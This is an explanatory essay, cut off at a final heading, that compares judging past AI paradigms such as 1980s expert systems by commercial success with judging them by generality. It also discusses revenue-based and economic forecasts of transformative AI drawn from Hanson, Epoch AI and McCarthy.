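# Commercial success and general intelligence as yardsticks for past AI paradigms

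## Expert systems, two meanings of failure, and reference classes

An expert system is a computer program that applies hand-written if-then rules, based on the knowledge of human specialists, to one narrow field such as blood infections or locomotive repair. Researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere developed the idea from the late 1960s onward. Many companies adopted it in the 1980s, and for most of that decade expert systems were the dominant approach, or paradigm, in artificial intelligence (AI).

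Writers on AI describe expert systems both as the field's first commercial success and as a dead end, two descriptions that seem to contradict each other. Firms ran the systems in everyday operations, the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) credited its XCON system with large yearly savings, and Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms* dates AI's first move beyond the laboratory to this period. But Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, writes that people came to view expert systems as a failed technology once they understood the limitations. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made a broader complaint in Pioneer Works' *Deep Thoughts of Artificial Minds*, a public debate with the physicist Adam Brown. According to the notes in Thoughtful Technologist's *Do LLMs Understand?*, LeCun said that enthusiasts of three generations of AI, the second of which included the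 expert systems of the 1980s, had expected human-level intelligence soon and had been wrong every time.

Both accounts can be right because they measure different things. The difference matters because forecasters use the record of past paradigms to estimate how far the present one will go.

### How an expert system works

The main parts of an expert system are a knowledge base, which holds rules, and an inference engine, a general program that applies those rules to the facts of a particular case. Nilsson's *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (2010) treats this separation as one of the innovations of MYCIN, a 1970s Stanford program that advised doctors on treating infections. Under one MYCIN rule, if an unknown bacterium was gram-negative (a result from a staining test), rod-shaped and anaerobic, there was suggestive evidence, with a weight of 0.6, that it was bacteroides. MYCIN began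 with 200 such rules and had almost 500 by 1978.

An invented adviser for home heating faults, with only three rules, is enough to show the mechanism:

- Rule 1: IF the radiators are cold AND the boiler's display is lit, THEN the fault is in the water circuit.
- Rule 2: IF the fault is in the water circuit AND the pressure gauge reads below 1 bar, THEN the system has lost water.
- Rule 3: IF the system has lost water AND there is a damp patch under a radiator, THEN replace that radiator's valve.

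Suppose a householder enters four facts: the radiators are cold, the display is lit, the gauge reads 0.4 bar, and there is a damp patch under the bedroom radiator. A forward-chaining engine starts from these facts and looks for any rule whose IF part they satisfy. At first only rule 1 qualifies, since rules 2 and 3 each need the conclusion of an earlier rule. Rule 1 adds the fact that the fault is in the water circuit. Together with the gauge reading, this satisfies rule 2, which adds the fact that the system has lost water. Rule 3 then applies, and the program recommends a new valve for the bedroom radiator.

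Backward chaining runs in the opposite direction. The engine starts from a possible conclusion, here "replace the valve", and looks for a rule that ends in it. Rule 3 does, but it requires a loss of water, which rule 2 concludes, and rule 2 requires the conclusion of rule 1. No rule concludes that radiators are cold or that a display is lit, so the program asks the householder about these first, then about the gauge, and last about the damp patch. A "no" at any step ends that line of inquiry. MYCIN mostly worked backward. It could also explain itself in a limited way, since a doctor who asked the reason for a question was told the conclusion the program was trying to establish. XCON, which turned customers' orders into complete computer configurations, used a forward-chaining language.

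Writing the rules was the expensive part of building an expert system. Specialists called knowledge engineers interviewed experts, drafted rules, ran them on test cases, traced each mistake back through the chain of rules, and returned to the expert to ask what to change. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, describes this cycle. It also reports a claim by Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor often called the father of expert systems, that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a professional's judgement. The claim had some support within a narrow field. When evaluators compared MYCIN's recommendations with their own, a majority of them found 70 percent of its therapies acceptable, and the investigators noted that Stanford faculty generally agreed less than three-quarters of the time under the same criteria.

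Expert systems did worse outside their field. In the heating adviser example, suppose a plumber drained the system that morning to move a radiator and spilled some water on the bedroom floor. The radiators are cold, the display is lit, the gauge is low and the carpet is damp. All three rules apply, and the program recommends a valve that nobody needs, because no rule mentions plumbers. If the display had been dark, no rule would have applied, and the householder would at least have noticed that the program gave no advice. Here the householder gets no such warning, because wrong advice looks the same as right advice.

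AI researchers call this property brittleness. Nilsson repeats, as hearsay, a story in which John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, told MYCIN about a male patient who had undergone amniocentesis, a test on pregnant women, and the program continued without flagging an error. The story fits the way MYCIN worked, because nobody had given it the rule that men do not become pregnant.

One could add a rule to ignore the gauge if someone drained the system today, but a person who has never repaired a boiler can think of dozens of further exceptions, and someone has to write a rule for each. New rules could also disturb old ones. Nilsson cites the textbook writers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who say that builders of systems with MYCIN-style weights often had to adjust the weights on many existing rules when they added new ones.

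### The course of the boom

XCON went into use at a DEC plant in New Hampshire in 1980, the same year American AI researchers founded their professional association, the AAAI. In 1982 Japan's government launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan for computers that could draw inferences from large stores of knowledge, and in 1983 the US defence research agency DARPA and the British government began large programmes of their own. Startups multiplied and big companies set up AI groups, but at the AAAI's 1984 meeting the Yale professor Drew McDermott warned of an "AI winter", in which disappointed sponsors would withdraw their money. Membership of the association, by Nilsson's figures, rose from around 5,000 to 16,421 in 1987. At the end of that year DARPA abandoned its flagship project, a self-driving land vehicle. Sales of expert-system tools slumped, several AI companies closed,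 and by the early 1990s the winter had come. Communications of the ACM says it lasted two decades, while Nilsson, who spent a career in the field, thinks it lasted only a season.

### The commercial and generality yardsticks

People who call expert systems a success usually apply a commercial yardstick, judging a paradigm by revenue, savings and adoption. Earlier AI programs had mostly stayed in the laboratory, so the 1980s were a clear advance by this standard.

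People who call expert systems a failure are usually judging them by generality, meaning how wide a range of tasks one system can do or learn. This standard is as old as the field. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) quotes the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, the summer meeting that launched AI as a discipline. Its organisers conjectured that a machine could in principle simulate any feature of intelligence. By 1957, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had a running program called General Problem Solver.

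The yardstick refers to one system, so breadth spread across separate programs does not meet it. Stanford researchers removed the medical rules from MYCIN, named the remainder EMYCIN, and used it to build advisers on subjects as far apart as tax planning and structural engineering. The advisers shared a general inference engine, but each was a separate program with its own rules, and nothing in the tax program helped to predict how a steel beam would behave.

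The history of Cyc suggests that expert systems were not narrow simply because companies had no reason to pay for breadth. From the early 1980s Doug Lenat, a former Stanford and Carnegie Mellon professor, set out to write down enough everyday knowledge for a program to read books and newspapers and learn the rest unaided. He estimated that this would take one person about 2,000 years. The project received generous support and grew to some 30 million rules, but Communications of the ACM reports that it never achieved its grand vision, in part because a single consistent knowledge base proved impossible. Cyc is only one project, so its failure does not show that every serious attempt to make hand-written knowledge general would fall short.

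Crossing the two yardsticks gives four possible verdicts on a paradigm.

| | One system covers a wide range of tasks | Each system covers a narrow field |
|---|---|---|
| Earned or saved money | Success on both yardsticks | Commercial success, generality failure: expert systems |
| Did not earn or save money | Generality success, commercial failure | Failure on both yardsticks |

Expert systems belong in the top right cell, where the two yardsticks give different results. If they were in the top left or bottom right, it would not matter which yardstick a writer had in mind.

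This placement is for the paradigm as a whole, and individual programs could be placed differently. PROSPECTOR, an expert system for mineral exploration, mapped likely molybdenum deposits at Mount Tolman in Washington State, and later drilling agreed with the map very well, including in a large region of ore that nobody had known about. A depressed minerals market then made the area unprofitable to mine, and PROSPECTOR's developers called the success "scientific rather than economic". Someone who asks whether the expert-system business lasted, instead of whether it ever made money, might also move the whole paradigm down a row.

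Critics sometimes mix the two standards. Senator's reasons for the bad reputation of expert systems include brittleness, a lack of common sense and an inability to learn, which are failures of generality, but also the expense of building and maintaining them, which is a commercial complaint. A reader therefore cannot tell from the phrase "failed technology" alone which failure the writer means.

### Transformative AI, reference classes and base rates

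Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The term comes from Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, where the comparison covers the agricultural revolution as well. Because so loose a definition leaves much to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed one. An AI system would qualify if it met any one of these conditions:

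- It could do everything that human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that then drives a transition of that size.
- It could perform, unaided and at a cost similar to that of human workers, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of its wages.
- It was itself a technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that became the main driver of such a transition.

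These conditions are very demanding, and readers tend to underrate them. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser reports that most people who encounter the short definition misunderstand it. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) adds that even with Karnofsky's examples, it is far from obvious what a change "comparable to" the Industrial Revolution would look like. The definition also matches neither yardstick. An AI that sped up one crucial area of science could be transformative while lacking many ordinary human abilities, and a profitable AI industry could bring about far less change than an industrial revolution.

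Forecasters often start from past cases to put a probability on something like this. The reference class is the set of past cases a forecaster treats as similar to the present one. The base rate is how often the outcome occurred within that class.

A builder promises a family a new kitchen in six weeks. They learn that the firm has fitted ten kitchens in the neighbourhood, four of them on time, which gives a base rate of 40 percent. But their kitchen involves moving the water pipes. Of the five earlier jobs that also involved this, only one was on time, so the rate drops to 20 percent. A neighbour objects that only a working sink and stove matter, and by that measure seven of the ten kitchens met the deadline. The estimate moved because the family changed which cases they counted and what they counted as success, not because they learned anything new about the builder's plans for their kitchen.

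Both changes can affect forecasts of AI. To estimate how likely large language models are to lead to transformative AI, a forecaster could take earlier AI paradigms as the reference class and count how many led to it. Counting expert systems as a failure assumes that they are similar enough to language models to belong in the class, that their outcome is settled, and that they did not lead to transformative AI. Because AI has had only a handful of paradigms, one failure can lower the base rate a good deal. Muehlhauser (2016), in a short study of past AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, reports having met a similar argument, that AI's history of repeated over-hype should shape expectations today. A forecaster who prefers the commercial yardstick would count expert systems as a success, but the base rate would then be the rate at which AI paradigms make money, which is evidence about transformative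 AI only if making money is a sign of progress towards it.

The choice of cases is just as open. LeCun's first generation, from the 1950s, includes the perceptron, an early neural network (a program that learns by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units). His second includes expert systems and the 1980s revival of neural networks. He counts both generations as disappointments, but today's language models are neural networks, so at least part of what he lists was an early stage of the current paradigm. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* begins its list of landmark discoveries on the road to language models with the neural networks of the 1950s and leaves out expert systems. The post uses the dates on that list to estimate the wait for the next big idea. Its rule of thumb is that if the last one arrived nine years ago, the next is about nine years away, with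 a one-in-four chance that it comes within three. LeCun's list, with two completed generations and no human-level intelligence from either, supports a much more pessimistic starting point.

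## The case for judging AI paradigms by revenue and adoption

The lists of discoveries and disappointments both leave out money. A forecaster who prefers the commercial yardstick would start instead with how much people paid for each paradigm's products and how far those products spread beyond the first enthusiastic buyers.

Revenue is an obvious measure to consider because transformative AI is largely an economic idea. One of Karnofsky's conditions for it refers to a share of the world's wages. The sellers of a system that met this condition could expect enormous sales, so today's sales are a small early amount of the same quantity. Forecasting from exam scores requires an extra theory about how scores turn into economic change. Revenue could miss some cases, though, because Karnofsky also allowed for surveillance systems or weapons that transform the world without earning much.

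Payment is also hard to fake. Developers can train a model on questions that resemble a test, or show an audience only the one attempt in ten that worked, but it is much harder to get thousands of firms to keep paying every month for something useless. This argument is weaker during a boom, when firms buy partly because their competitors are buying and sellers can temporarily raise sales by charging less than the product costs to run, so renewals after the boom are better evidence than first purchases.

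Technical results from different periods are often impossible to compare. Nobody can say whether the marks medical evaluators gave MYCIN were better or worse than a 2026 model's score on a programming test. But spending on AI in 1986 and 2026 can be compared by adjusting for inflation or by measuring it as a share of the economy.

Revenue tests are also harder to redefine afterwards than tests of intelligence. For decades many people regarded good chess as a sign of intelligence, but after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, it became common to say that chess had only ever needed fast search. A bet about sales is harder to reinterpret. For example, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, bet his colleague Alex Tabarrok that OpenAI's GPT language models would earn less than $1 billion. Some 360 people gave forecasts on *Will Robin Hanson win a bet*, a question on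 the public forecasting site Metaculus. The question set the deadline at the start of 2025, and their combined estimate of Hanson's chances was 0.1 percent. When describing the bet, Hanson had said that a billion dollars is tiny in the world economy, so losing would not refute his broader view. People can still argue about which threshold matters, but there is much less room to argue about whether sales have crossed it.

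### Hanson's argument from past booms

Hanson accepts the commercial yardstick and draws a sceptical forecast from it. He gives the short version in *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. "GPT" in the title stands for general-purpose technology, one that spreads to most of the economy over time, such as steam or electricity. He had given a longer version on a Future of Life Institute podcast, *Robin Hanson on Predicting the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, when GPT-3 was still the latest sensation.

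Hanson bases part of his argument on his own experience. As a graduate student in Chicago in the early 1980s, he read about programs by Doug Lenat, the founder of Cyc, and saw news stories predicting that AI was about to transform the economy. He believed the stories, left for Silicon Valley in 1984 and worked as an AI researcher until 1993, through the peak and collapse of the expert-system boom. He now thinks he fell for the hype, and he sees the present excitement as a repeat.

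On Overcoming Bias, he counts four cycles since 1900 in which share prices and enthusiasm for automation rose and fell roughly together. The first three stock booms ended around 1929, 1973 and 2000, and he expects the fourth to end soon. None of the first three cycles brought the rapid transformation that enthusiasts expected. His reference class therefore includes any period when many people believed that machines were about to take over human work, not just AI paradigms.

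It is unclear how low a probability this record supports. Hanson told the Future of Life Institute that if people have made the same kind of forecast five times, the chance that it comes true this time is perhaps no more than one in five, which could still be high enough to deserve attention. As a lower limit, he said only that a fast view of AI progress deserves a higher probability than UFOs being aliens, which he put at roughly one in a thousand. A probability of one in five would justify very different preparations from one slightly over one in a thousand.

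The cycles are also less regular than the summary suggests. In the interview, Hanson placed the bursts of interest in AI and automation about 30 years apart, including one in the 1930s, after the 1929 crash. The expert-system business collapsed in the late 1980s, a decade or more before the share-price peak he groups it with. He also thought the current boom was near its tail end or past its peak, but at the time of the interview the large sales of generative AI (models that produce text, code, images or other content) had hardly begun. The pattern may indicate how these episodes tend to turn out, but it has been a poor guide to when one will end.

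Hanson also argues, without relying on dates, that general-purpose technologies take decades to have large effects. Their users have to reorganise their work and acquire complementary capital, meaning the other equipment, skills and routines that make the technology useful. Electric power is a standard example. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little, because their buildings were still laid out around a central drive shaft. The large gains came when owners put a small motor on each machine and rearranged the factory to suit the flow of work, which required new buildings and retrained staff. Hanson thinks the internet followed the same course. Its big effects came much later than the enthusiasts of the 1990s had promised, and mostly in forms that older economics could explain.

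He concludes from this that AI will take decades to have a big economic impact. He acknowledges that millions of people already pay roughly $10 a month for language models, but says the interesting question is about effects large enough to show up in the growth of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything an economy produces) or in workforce participation (the share of adults who have or want jobs).

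The interview adds some evidence of this kind from Hanson's study of how automated about 900 kinds of jobs in the United States were in each year from 1999 to 2019. Automation did not speed up. The features that made a job likely to be automated stayed the same, and jobs that became more automated did not systematically gain or lose workers or pay. These findings count against people who were announcing an automation revolution in those years, but they cannot count against generative AI because the data end before anyone was selling much of it.

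Hanson's milestone for a transformed economy is the point at which computers and software earn as much income as human workers. To estimate the wait, he compares how far machines have come in 20 years with how far they still have to go. If the remaining distance is five times the distance covered, the wait is a century. His own past estimates came to several centuries. Hanson acknowledges that the method assumes progress continues at its past pace, and he treats a sudden acceleration as a separate scenario that would need its own evidence.

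A bust would not settle whether a technology will succeed in the long run. Railway companies in the 19th-century United States borrowed heavily and built far more line than the country yet needed, and EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) describes how their bankruptcies led to the financial panic of 1873. Railways nevertheless became a foundation of the economy. Canals fared worse, because railways replaced them. A forecaster who applied the commercial yardstick in 1874 would have called railways a failure, so the verdict depends heavily on when it is made. Hanson himself thinks transformative AI will probably arrive eventually, unless falling population halts innovation first.

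### Epoch AI's revenue curve

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, argues that the thing to watch is whether AI sales keep growing much faster than sales did in earlier booms. It tracks the combined run-rate revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which is recent sales scaled up to a full year. By the paper's count, this revenue tripled in 2024, grew more than fourfold in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between the start of 2026 and August. Technology companies with sales above $1 billion very rarely grow by more than 100 percent a year, and growth normally slows as a company gets larger, but the two companies' combined growth accelerated.

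The combined revenue total mixes two accounting methods. When customers buy through a cloud platform, OpenAI counts only the share that the platform passes on to it, while Anthropic counts everything the customer paid. You and Bye suspect that growth may already be slowing within 2026. The combined run rate nearly doubled in the first quarter, to about $55 billion, but then took around four months to double again. They warn against taking such calculations literally, because the underlying dates and amounts are uncertain.

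Sales of a new product usually follow an S-curve, slow at first, then rapid, then flat once most likely buyers have it. Long stretches of growth are often several S-curves stacked on top of each other. OpenAI reportedly earned $28 million in 2022, mostly before ChatGPT existed. After the chatbot's launch, its annualised revenue passed $1 billion in 2023, and revenue growth slowed to a tripling in 2024. According to You and Bye, something similar may have happened around the end of 2025, when coding agents (programs that carry out software tasks with little supervision) became good enough for many firms to rely on. If so, the present burst of growth could fade within months unless another ability, such as handling large projects or general office work, starts a new one.

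You and Bye separate revenue growth from diffusion and growth from progress. Diffusion is the spread of existing abilities, as when a bank's programmers start using a coding agent that was already on sale last year. Growth from progress comes when a new model can do work that no earlier model could, and customers pay for it. Diffusion slows after a few years as the supply of new customers runs out, whereas progress can keep adding to sales for as long as models improve. You and Bye say that both have played a key role so far, but they do not estimate how much each contributed, and the split cannot be worked out from total revenue alone.

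Wider adoption alone could greatly increase the industry's revenue. If model development stopped tomorrow, they write, revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while. If combined revenue passes $300 billion in the next year and capabilities then stop improving in August 2027, they still expect AI to become a trillion-dollar industry eventually.

The calculation that has drawn the most attention extrapolates the two companies' revenue, which is about one-thousandth of the world economy. You and Bye introduce it with the words "very naively" and say that it is not a reasonable forecast. Revenue that triples every year grows about ninefold in two years, which they round to tenfold. At that rate it grows a thousandfold in six years, and the revenue of AI companies would then equal today's entire world economy. They conclude that within six years, either the growth slows down or AI will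 have dramatically reshaped the economy.

The result depends heavily on the growth rate but barely on the starting point. Starting with the whole generative AI market, which the newsletter Exponential View estimates at nearly $200 billion a year, would bring the date forward by only seven or eight months. You and Bye also describe how growth might slow, from tripling each year to doubling, then to 50 percent, then to the 20 or 30 percent typical of large technology companies. The table compares constant tripling with a version of that slowdown in which each stage lasts one year and growth then stays at 25 percent.

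| Years after August 2026 | Revenue if it triples every year | Revenue if growth slows | Sales added that year by tripling, as a share of today's world economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.3 trillion | $0.3 trillion | 0.2% |
| 2 | $0.9 trillion | $0.6 trillion | 0.6% |
| 3 | $2.8 trillion | $0.9 trillion | 1.8% |
| 4 | $8.5 trillion | $1.2 trillion | 5.4% |
| 5 | $26 trillion | $1.5 trillion | 16% |
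| 6 | $77 trillion | $1.8 trillion | 49% |

After six years the two versions differ by a factor of more than 40. (Exact tripling falls short of the full world economy because of rounding in the original calculation.) The two versions are identical in the first year, so another tripling by August 2027 would be consistent with both.

### Opposite forecasts from one yardstick

Hanson judges AI by its economic effects, as do You and Bye, but their expectations are the opposite of his. Hanson finds that AI's effects on the whole economy are small and expects them to stay small for decades. You and Bye look at how fast one sector is growing and ask what would happen if that growth continued.

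The last column of the table shows how both can be looking at the same facts. Even if revenue tripled every year, the extra sales would come to 0.2 percent of the world economy in the first year and 0.6 percent in the second. Growth of the world economy varies by more than that from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI, so the effect would stand out only in the third or fourth year. Revenue is an early signal with many false alarms, while GDP growth is a late one that would look much the same for the next year or two whether or not the curve continued. That delay is awkward for Hanson's advice to set up insurance against many people losing their jobs at once, since people have to arrange insurance before the loss.

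Revenue and GDP also measure different things. When a law firm spends $1 million on AI and cuts its spending on outside contractors by the same amount, AI revenue rises by $1 million and GDP may not change. You and Bye set aside the exact relation between revenue and GDP, saying only that a new industry with sales above $10 trillion a year would have a dramatic effect on the world. Epoch AI estimated in August 2026 that official GDP figures understate US growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they miss value created by chip designers that own no factories, mainly Nvidia. That is larger than the first entry in the table's last column, although the table covers the whole world.

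How AI sales affect GDP depends on the organisations that buy. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that human and organisational change will limit the pace of transformation more than progress in capabilities will, though they call advanced AI a transformative general-purpose technology and expect it to keep improving quickly. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by two of the three published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, similarly classes AI with electricity and the internet as a "normal" technology that could still be transformative.

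Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but new drugs must still go through clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and the need to protect patients. A drug company could triple its spending on AI every year for several years before any patient received an additional medicine. The AI company's revenue would then follow You and Bye's curve, while public health would follow Hanson's. But Kapoor and colleagues do not think the delay is fixed. They want researchers to ask whether regulators and companies could make testing faster, for instance by doing more of it by computer simulation. A forecaster who accepts their account should therefore follow institutional reform as closely as sales.

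Some economists who accept the main technical claims of the AI companies still expect a long delay. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, write that an explosion in capabilities is already happening, but they think annual growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a baseline. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has spoken of 10 to 15 percent, and others in the industry of 30 percent or more. Even 4 to 5 percent would be very high for a rich country and would surely count as a noticeable effect on Hanson's statistic, so their forecast is much faster than his. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two camps may disagree more because of the beliefs they start from than because of their beliefs about AI, since they stay far apart even when they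 have an incentive to agree.

Another argument is that generative AI will skip much of the delay. Hanson quotes Andrew McAfee, an MIT researcher on technology and business, who expects it to have effects sooner than steam or electricity did because it spreads over the internet and people can use it in ordinary language. Hanson answers that adding economic value takes much more than language and an internet connection, and that many firms have found it hard. The revenue figures support McAfee on how quickly people buy generative AI, but they do not settle Hanson's point about what buyers manage to do with it.

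### Whether a revenue curve predicts anything

The most serious objection to the revenue argument is that a revenue curve doesn't show why growth would continue. A supermarket chain with sales of $4 billion a year, growing at 15 percent, would overtake today's world economy in about 73 years. Nobody concludes that the chain will transform civilisation, because its growth will stop when it runs out of towns and people eat only so much. A forecaster who extends the AI revenue curve to a size possible only with transformative AI, and then cites the curve as evidence that transformative AI is coming, has assumed the conclusion.

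This is a correct criticism of simply extrapolating revenue, and people who use revenue to forecast mostly accept it. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model (2025)*, by the AI Futures Project, includes a version of the calculation in which $20 billion of revenue, multiplying by 4.1 each year, reaches $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The forecasters call this somewhat silly, because every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off. They still give it some weight because AI could in principle do everything. But they base their main forecast on measured capabilities, partly because revenue trends change all the time and they want to predict what causes the changes, and partly because nobody knows how much revenue would indicate general intelligence.

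The reply is to explain what would keep revenue growing. A supermarket cannot sell people unlimited food, but an AI company whose models improve can sell a kind of work this year that it could not sell last year, and the total amount of paid work in the world is very large. You and Bye add a feedback loop, in which revenue pays for more computing power, which produces better models, which bring in more revenue. If the models stopped improving, or if extra computing power stopped helping, the revenue curve would flatten like the others.

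Revenue figures become evidence once a forecaster estimates how likely they would be under each hypothesis. Suppose she gives a 10 percent chance that AI sales could grow to the size of the whole economy, and a 90 percent chance that AI is an ordinary new industry. She thinks revenue is 80 percent likely to triple again next year in the first case and 20 percent likely in the second. If it does triple, her 10 percent should rise to about 31 percent. But suppose she thought ordinary industries often have one more good year, and put the second figure at 60 percent. The same tripling would then raise her estimate only to about 13 percent.

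So the strength of the curve as evidence depends on how surprising the growth would be if AI were an ordinary industry, which can't be read off the curve. The history of other companies can help estimate this, which is why You and Bye stress how rare such growth is at this size. It also matters where the new sales come from. If next year's growth comes mainly from more programmers adopting the coding agents of 2026, an ordinary industry would produce that too. Growth from kinds of work that no model could do in 2026 would give the forecaster a better reason to move towards the first hypothesis.

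## The case for judging AI paradigms by general competence

A forecaster who asks whether new sales come from new kinds of work is already asking about generality. People who judge paradigms by generality ask about it directly, without considering sales.

AI researchers made this case long before language models existed. In *Eye on the Prize*, Nilsson (1995) described how the field had moved from its original goal of general problem-solving towards "performance programs", which are highly competent in one limited area. Expert systems fit that description.

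### Why researchers turned to narrow programs

Part of the reason was money. Nilsson (2010) recalls that when he proposed work on general-purpose robots in the 1970s and 1980s, potential sponsors asked what exactly the robot was going to do. Sponsors with a specific problem to solve were seldom satisfied with the answer that it was general-purpose. Reputation mattered too. In a passage that Santilli reproduces on a personal website, Nilsson complained that a concern for "respectability" had led some researchers to concentrate on aids to human thought instead of trying to mechanise human-level intelligence. They had made solid progress and did not want to risk the credit it had earned them.

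Narrow problems also turned out to have shortcuts. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that winning at chess would require general intelligence, but programmers built programs that won through fast search and could not even play checkers.

Many researchers stopped trying to build general systems because of their sponsors and concern for their reputations, so the narrowness of 1980s programs is weaker evidence about what AI could have done than it first appears. Cyc, however, did try for breadth and fell short.

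In 1995 Nilsson thought that a return to generality had begun. He expected the new programs to use specialised ones as tools, much as people do, and elsewhere he called such systems "habile". A habile system could learn to operate a tax program instead of having its own tax rules. The return was slower than he expected, and fifteen years later he still described most laboratory projects as "niche" systems. But the design he had in mind resembles the coding agents of 2026, which do much of their work by running other software.

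In 1996, Nilsson also set the concrete challenge of building a robot that could run errands in an ordinary office building for a year without going back to the factory for reprogramming. It would have to perform, or learn to perform, any task that people there could reasonably expect of a machine with its sensors and limbs. He thought the robot's builders could not anticipate all of these tasks, so it would have to plan and learn on the job.

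Some of Nilsson's colleagues thought this was the wrong goal. Pat Hayes and Ken Ford, of the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida, pointed out that AI programs already outperformed people in many areas, that aeroplanes fly without imitating birds, and that there is no shortage of humans. Nilsson replied that people would keep trying, both to replace expensive workers and out of scientific curiosity about the brain. Whichever goal researchers should pursue, forecasters of transformative AI still need to know how much human work machines can do.

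### A medical program without patients

John McCarthy's *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984) gave the most detailed account of what the narrow programs lacked. Its main example was MYCIN, although McCarthy thought well of the program. He wrote that when doctors used MYCIN as intended, it scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and on a par with experts in bacterial diseases.

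McCarthy then listed what MYCIN could have information about, which he called its ontology: bacteria, symptoms, tests, possible sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments. Doctors, hospitals, illness and death were missing. Even patients were not really included, although the program asked many questions about the patient at hand. None of its variables could stand for a patient, so it never compared one patient's infection with another's. McCarthy thought this would make it difficult to modify MYCIN to learn from experience.

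His best-known example is cholera. If a doctor told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in his intestines, it recommended two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die from loss of fluids long before that. MYCIN had the right fact about the bacteria but no way to represent the patient getting worse during treatment.

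For the same reason, MYCIN could not make a prognosis. It could not estimate when a patient would go home or predict what would happen if a doctor gave him penicillin. The doctors who supplied the rules had thought about the effects of each treatment, but the rules contained only their conclusions.

McCarthy doubted that more rules of this kind would be enough. People know that two objects often make a noise when they collide, and they can use this fact to make a noise, avoid making one, or explain a noise or a silence. In an expert system, a rule includes the fact only as a step in one procedure, so a programmer has to think of the other uses and write them separately.

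McCarthy's *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984) claims only that some of these systems need it. Answering questions after the lecture on which the paper is based, McCarthy said that many useful things can be done without common sense, and gave MYCIN and chess programs as examples. His *What is common sense and what programs need it* (1983) says that many impressive programs need little common sense, but that general intelligence requires it. It adds that until programs have some common sense, a person has to judge whether a program is usable in a given situation.

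A doctor who notices that a cholera patient needs fluids supplies an ability that MYCIN lacks. Similarly, when a firm reported savings from an expert system, some of the credit belonged to employees who knew when to ignore it, which complicates the use of commercial success as a yardstick.

### Dreyfus and the first step

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised AI research from the 1960s onward, rejected the defence that expert systems' narrow success was at least a start. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), he credits the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel with identifying the mistake of treating a limited early success as the beginning of a route known to reach its destination. Dreyfus compares this to someone who climbs a hill and concludes that they will reach the sky if they carry on.

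Dreyfus also doubted that rule-based AI would achieve general competence. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that people handle ordinary situations through bodily skill and a sense of what matters, rather than a large store of facts and rules. Any attempt to write this understanding down as rules, he argued, needs further rules about when to apply them.

The point about first steps is a sound warning against assuming success, but it gives no reason to expect failure, because some early successes do lead to something larger. One way to tell which ones do is to ask whether success in one field makes the next field easier. With expert systems it mostly did not, since each new adviser built with EMYCIN needed its own rules.

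Language models do much better on this test, because one round of training on a large amount of text improves their performance in many fields at once. They also do not depend on hand-written rules, which were the main target of Dreyfus's argument. His claim that understanding needs a body, if true, would still apply to them.

### The argument against counting revenue

Put together, these points support an argument against using a paradigm's earnings to forecast transformative AI:

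1. A forecast of transformative AI is mainly a forecast about systems that can do, or learn to do, a very wide range of work.
2. A narrow product can earn money for ever without becoming such a system.
3. So the earnings of a narrow product say nothing about when such a system will arrive.

The claim about narrow products is hard to dispute. Accounting software has sold well for decades, but nobody expects it to develop unrelated abilities such as writing novels. The claim about what forecasters want to know is mostly right, though Karnofsky's definition leaves room for exceptions.

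Narrow products can earn money, but this does not show that earnings and generality are unrelated. Similarly, many people with a cough do not have pneumonia, yet a cough still makes pneumonia a little more likely. How strongly earnings indicate generality depends, as with the revenue curve, on what customers are paying for.

### Narrow programs and whole jobs

Senator's list of technical limits overlaps with McCarthy's but adds that expert systems had difficulty with incomplete or uncertain information. MYCIN's designers used numerical weights to try to deal with this. Expert systems' inability to learn was serious because the world keeps changing. McCarthy mentions that doctors understood the bacteria behind Legionnaires' disease only after MYCIN was finished. When a user entered a bacterium not included in the program, MYCIN returned "unrecognized response".

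Senator also points out that an expert system often handled only a small part of a professional's work, so even a very good one had little effect on overall productivity. Diagnosis, for example, is a small part of a doctor's work.

Suppose a doctor works 50 hours a week and spends five of them on diagnosis. A perfect diagnostic program would save at most five hours, and once a narrow program does its part well, improving it saves no more time. A mediocre program that could do half of every part of the job would save 25 hours.

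Large organisations had a related problem. Several agents may each handle part of one airline reservation over several days. Senator notes that the database is the central technology for such work, so any AI has to fit closely around it. Customers also showed little interest in the inference engine, the general part of an expert system, because an empty one left them to write the rules themselves. They wanted programs that already contained knowledge of their industry.

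Generality matters even to someone who cares only about money. A system that can do only a tenth of a job can be worth at most about a tenth of the wage, unless it does that tenth better than the worker did or makes new work possible.

### Applying the yardstick to language models

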